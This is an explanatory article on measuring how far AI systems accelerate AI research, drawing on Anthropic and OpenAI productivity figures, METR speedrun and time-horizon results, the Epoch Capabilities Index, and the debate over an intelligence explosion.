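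Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because more code isn't necessarily better code. Human review of the new code has become a bottleneck.

The fourfold productivity gain in the calibration comes from a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that their output with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, was four times what it would have been on the same projects without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases.

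Anthropic's evidence on research judgement is also weaker than it first appears. Mythos Preview chose a better next step than a human researcher 64 per cent of the time, as judged by a version of Claude, but the test used 129 moments that Anthropic had picked because the researcher had taken a detour. On another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

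AI does much better when people define the problem. In one project, Claude agents looked for ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

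In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It rates research work on a scale developed by Epoch AI, from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic says AI "leads" the work at AL4, where it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

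Anthropic derived the index from internal messages and documents, and used its own models to make the ratings. Even if the ratings are right, the index measures a share of the work rather than a gain in research speed. If the 26 per cent took no time and the rest went at its old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The share can't keep growing as it did between February and August, because it can't exceed 100 per cent. AI labour has no such limit, so it can grow very differently from the share.

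Mint also reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. No company has come closer to publishing a count of its AI workforce. But an agent might be designing an experiment or just watching a log file, so the count can't be converted into an equivalent number of human workers.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides the total time the company's agents run by eight hours to get "agent-workdays". By mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. OpenAI doesn't say how much human work an agent-workday is worth. If it were worth a third of a person's day, the agents would have been doing about as much work as the human staff. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio measures how much work the company hands to agents,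 not how many researchers they could replace.

OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. But the agents still needed a good deal of help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

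OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but it notes that its compute had also grown significantly. It expects the pace of overall progress to increase less than these figures, as Amdahl's law would suggest.

### AI researchers working alone

Anthropic tests each new model on the same task, speeding up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

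METR found much smaller gains on a similar task, the NanoGPT speedrun. In this public contest, volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and since May 2024 they had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR compared what people and AI spent on further gains.

METR estimated that each 1 per cent gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It based this on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's assessment of past improvements. It then had AI models try to improve on the March 2026 record without human help, with up to $10,000 each for running the model and its experiments. Opus 4.8 increased the speed by about 1.5 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by about 1 per cent. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, made no real progress.

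The expenditure horizon is METR's term for the budget at which people and AI achieve equal gains. AI is cheaper than people below that budget and more expensive above it. The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the AI agents found some gains cheaply at first but almost none after spending a few thousand dollars.

Much of the difference between the two tests' results comes from the code they start with. Anthropic's test begins with code that has plenty of room for improvement, and the company warns against reading the multiple as a real-world gain. The speedrun agents began with code that people had already improved dozens of times. AI therefore seems to find the easy improvements quickly and then run out of them, as would a system that keeps redesigning its own scaffold. If research in general worked this way, each new model would quickly make the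 easy gains, and further growth would depend on people or on the next model.

METR's estimate of the cost of human labour is very uncertain, and METR tested only older models. It also tested AI working alone, while AI companies mostly use people and AI together. People who know when to use an agent could do better than either people or AI alone, although METR's earlier work found that people using AI sometimes do worse than people without it.

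Speeding up code is an unusually easy kind of research to check, and the evidence on more open-ended research is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite two papers. *Can LLMs generate novel research ideas?* (Si and colleagues, 2025) found that AI's ideas for AI research were rated highly compared with human ones, and *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) found weaknesses in both AI's research taste and its execution.

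### Has progress sped up?

METR defines an AI system's time horizon as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons have grown faster in recent years, but the doubling time depends on where the trend line starts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives three values for the doubling time.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth rate per year |
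|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | About 196 days | 1.3 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 1.9 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 2.8 |

In March, METR corrected an error that had inflated some recent time horizons by up to a fifth. Anthropic puts their current doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven. By mid-2026, the best models had reached the limit of what METR's current tasks can reliably measure. METR measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview and considers anything above 16 hours unreliable.

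Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index looks steadier. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. A later estimate, with data up to September 2026, puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

AI labour probably did not cause the change in 2024. The change came almost a year before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, and Claude wrote hardly any of the company's code at the time of the change. Progress can therefore speed up sharply for reasons other than AI labour.

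The steady rise since then also looks much like what outside inputs would produce. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase, that adds about 10 points a year, and threefold yearly gains in efficiency add another 7. The total of 17 points a year is slightly more than the index has risen. This is only a rough check, because data on training compute since 2024 are scarce. AI might also have been making up for a slowdown in some other input, which can't be detected from the index.

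In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam concludes that AI helps to improve itself but is far from a runaway process. He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, which uses a fourfold productivity gain, implies that it would have to be only 1.8 times as strong. But their method gives about 7 times if the gain was 1.4-fold, and about 5 times if the gain was fourfold and labour has a weight of one third. Much of the apparent disagreement could therefore come from how far one trusts engineers' reports of their own productivity.

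Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's other arguments: AI automates only short pieces of research, each further gain in capability speeds up research by less, and faster progress needs exponentially more chips and money. Naam also saw no sign yet that progress was accelerating, but he conceded that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might too. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom Noahpinion also cites, find that progress has accelerated but that each step has cost more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Like Thorstad's objection, this makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

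A newer METR report on Anthropic is evidence against Naam's claim that there was no acceleration. According to Noahpinion, METR found that the company's progress sped up in late 2025 and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. Woodhouse reports in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic has acknowledged its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025.

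If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, and AI contributed little before, then AI accounts for about 40 per cent of Anthropic's current progress (0.8 out of a pace of 2, where the old pace was 1). The other 60 per cent would continue without AI's contribution. This is the most direct estimate so far of how much growth comes from AI helping to build AI, but outsiders can't check it, because METR used private data and Anthropic's own capability index instead of Epoch's. The 80 per cent is also a guess.

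Woodhouse concludes that Anthropic has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term for a system that designs and develops its successor entirely by itself. A loop below the threshold can also double the pace of progress. Suppose the strength of the loop is 0.5, and research staff and chips keep growing as before. Each gain in efficiency then leads to another half as large. The total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or 2, so efficiency eventually grows twice as fast as it would without the loop. Growth continues at the higher rate only as long as staff and chips keep growing.

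The METR report led several forecasters to expect powerful AI sooner. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of these changes but thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had published much of the evidence months earlier. He put the chance of AI fully automating AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. These forecasts are mostly based on the same few measurements, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

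Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that by late November OpenAI had published figures on how its models' pretraining perplexity had improved over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI asked other companies to do the same and proposed using the measure to help pace AI development. Such figures could show whether pretraining progress is speeding up, but not why. To help explain the cause, Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how much training compute they use, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI systems, and what share of their technical advances AI produces.
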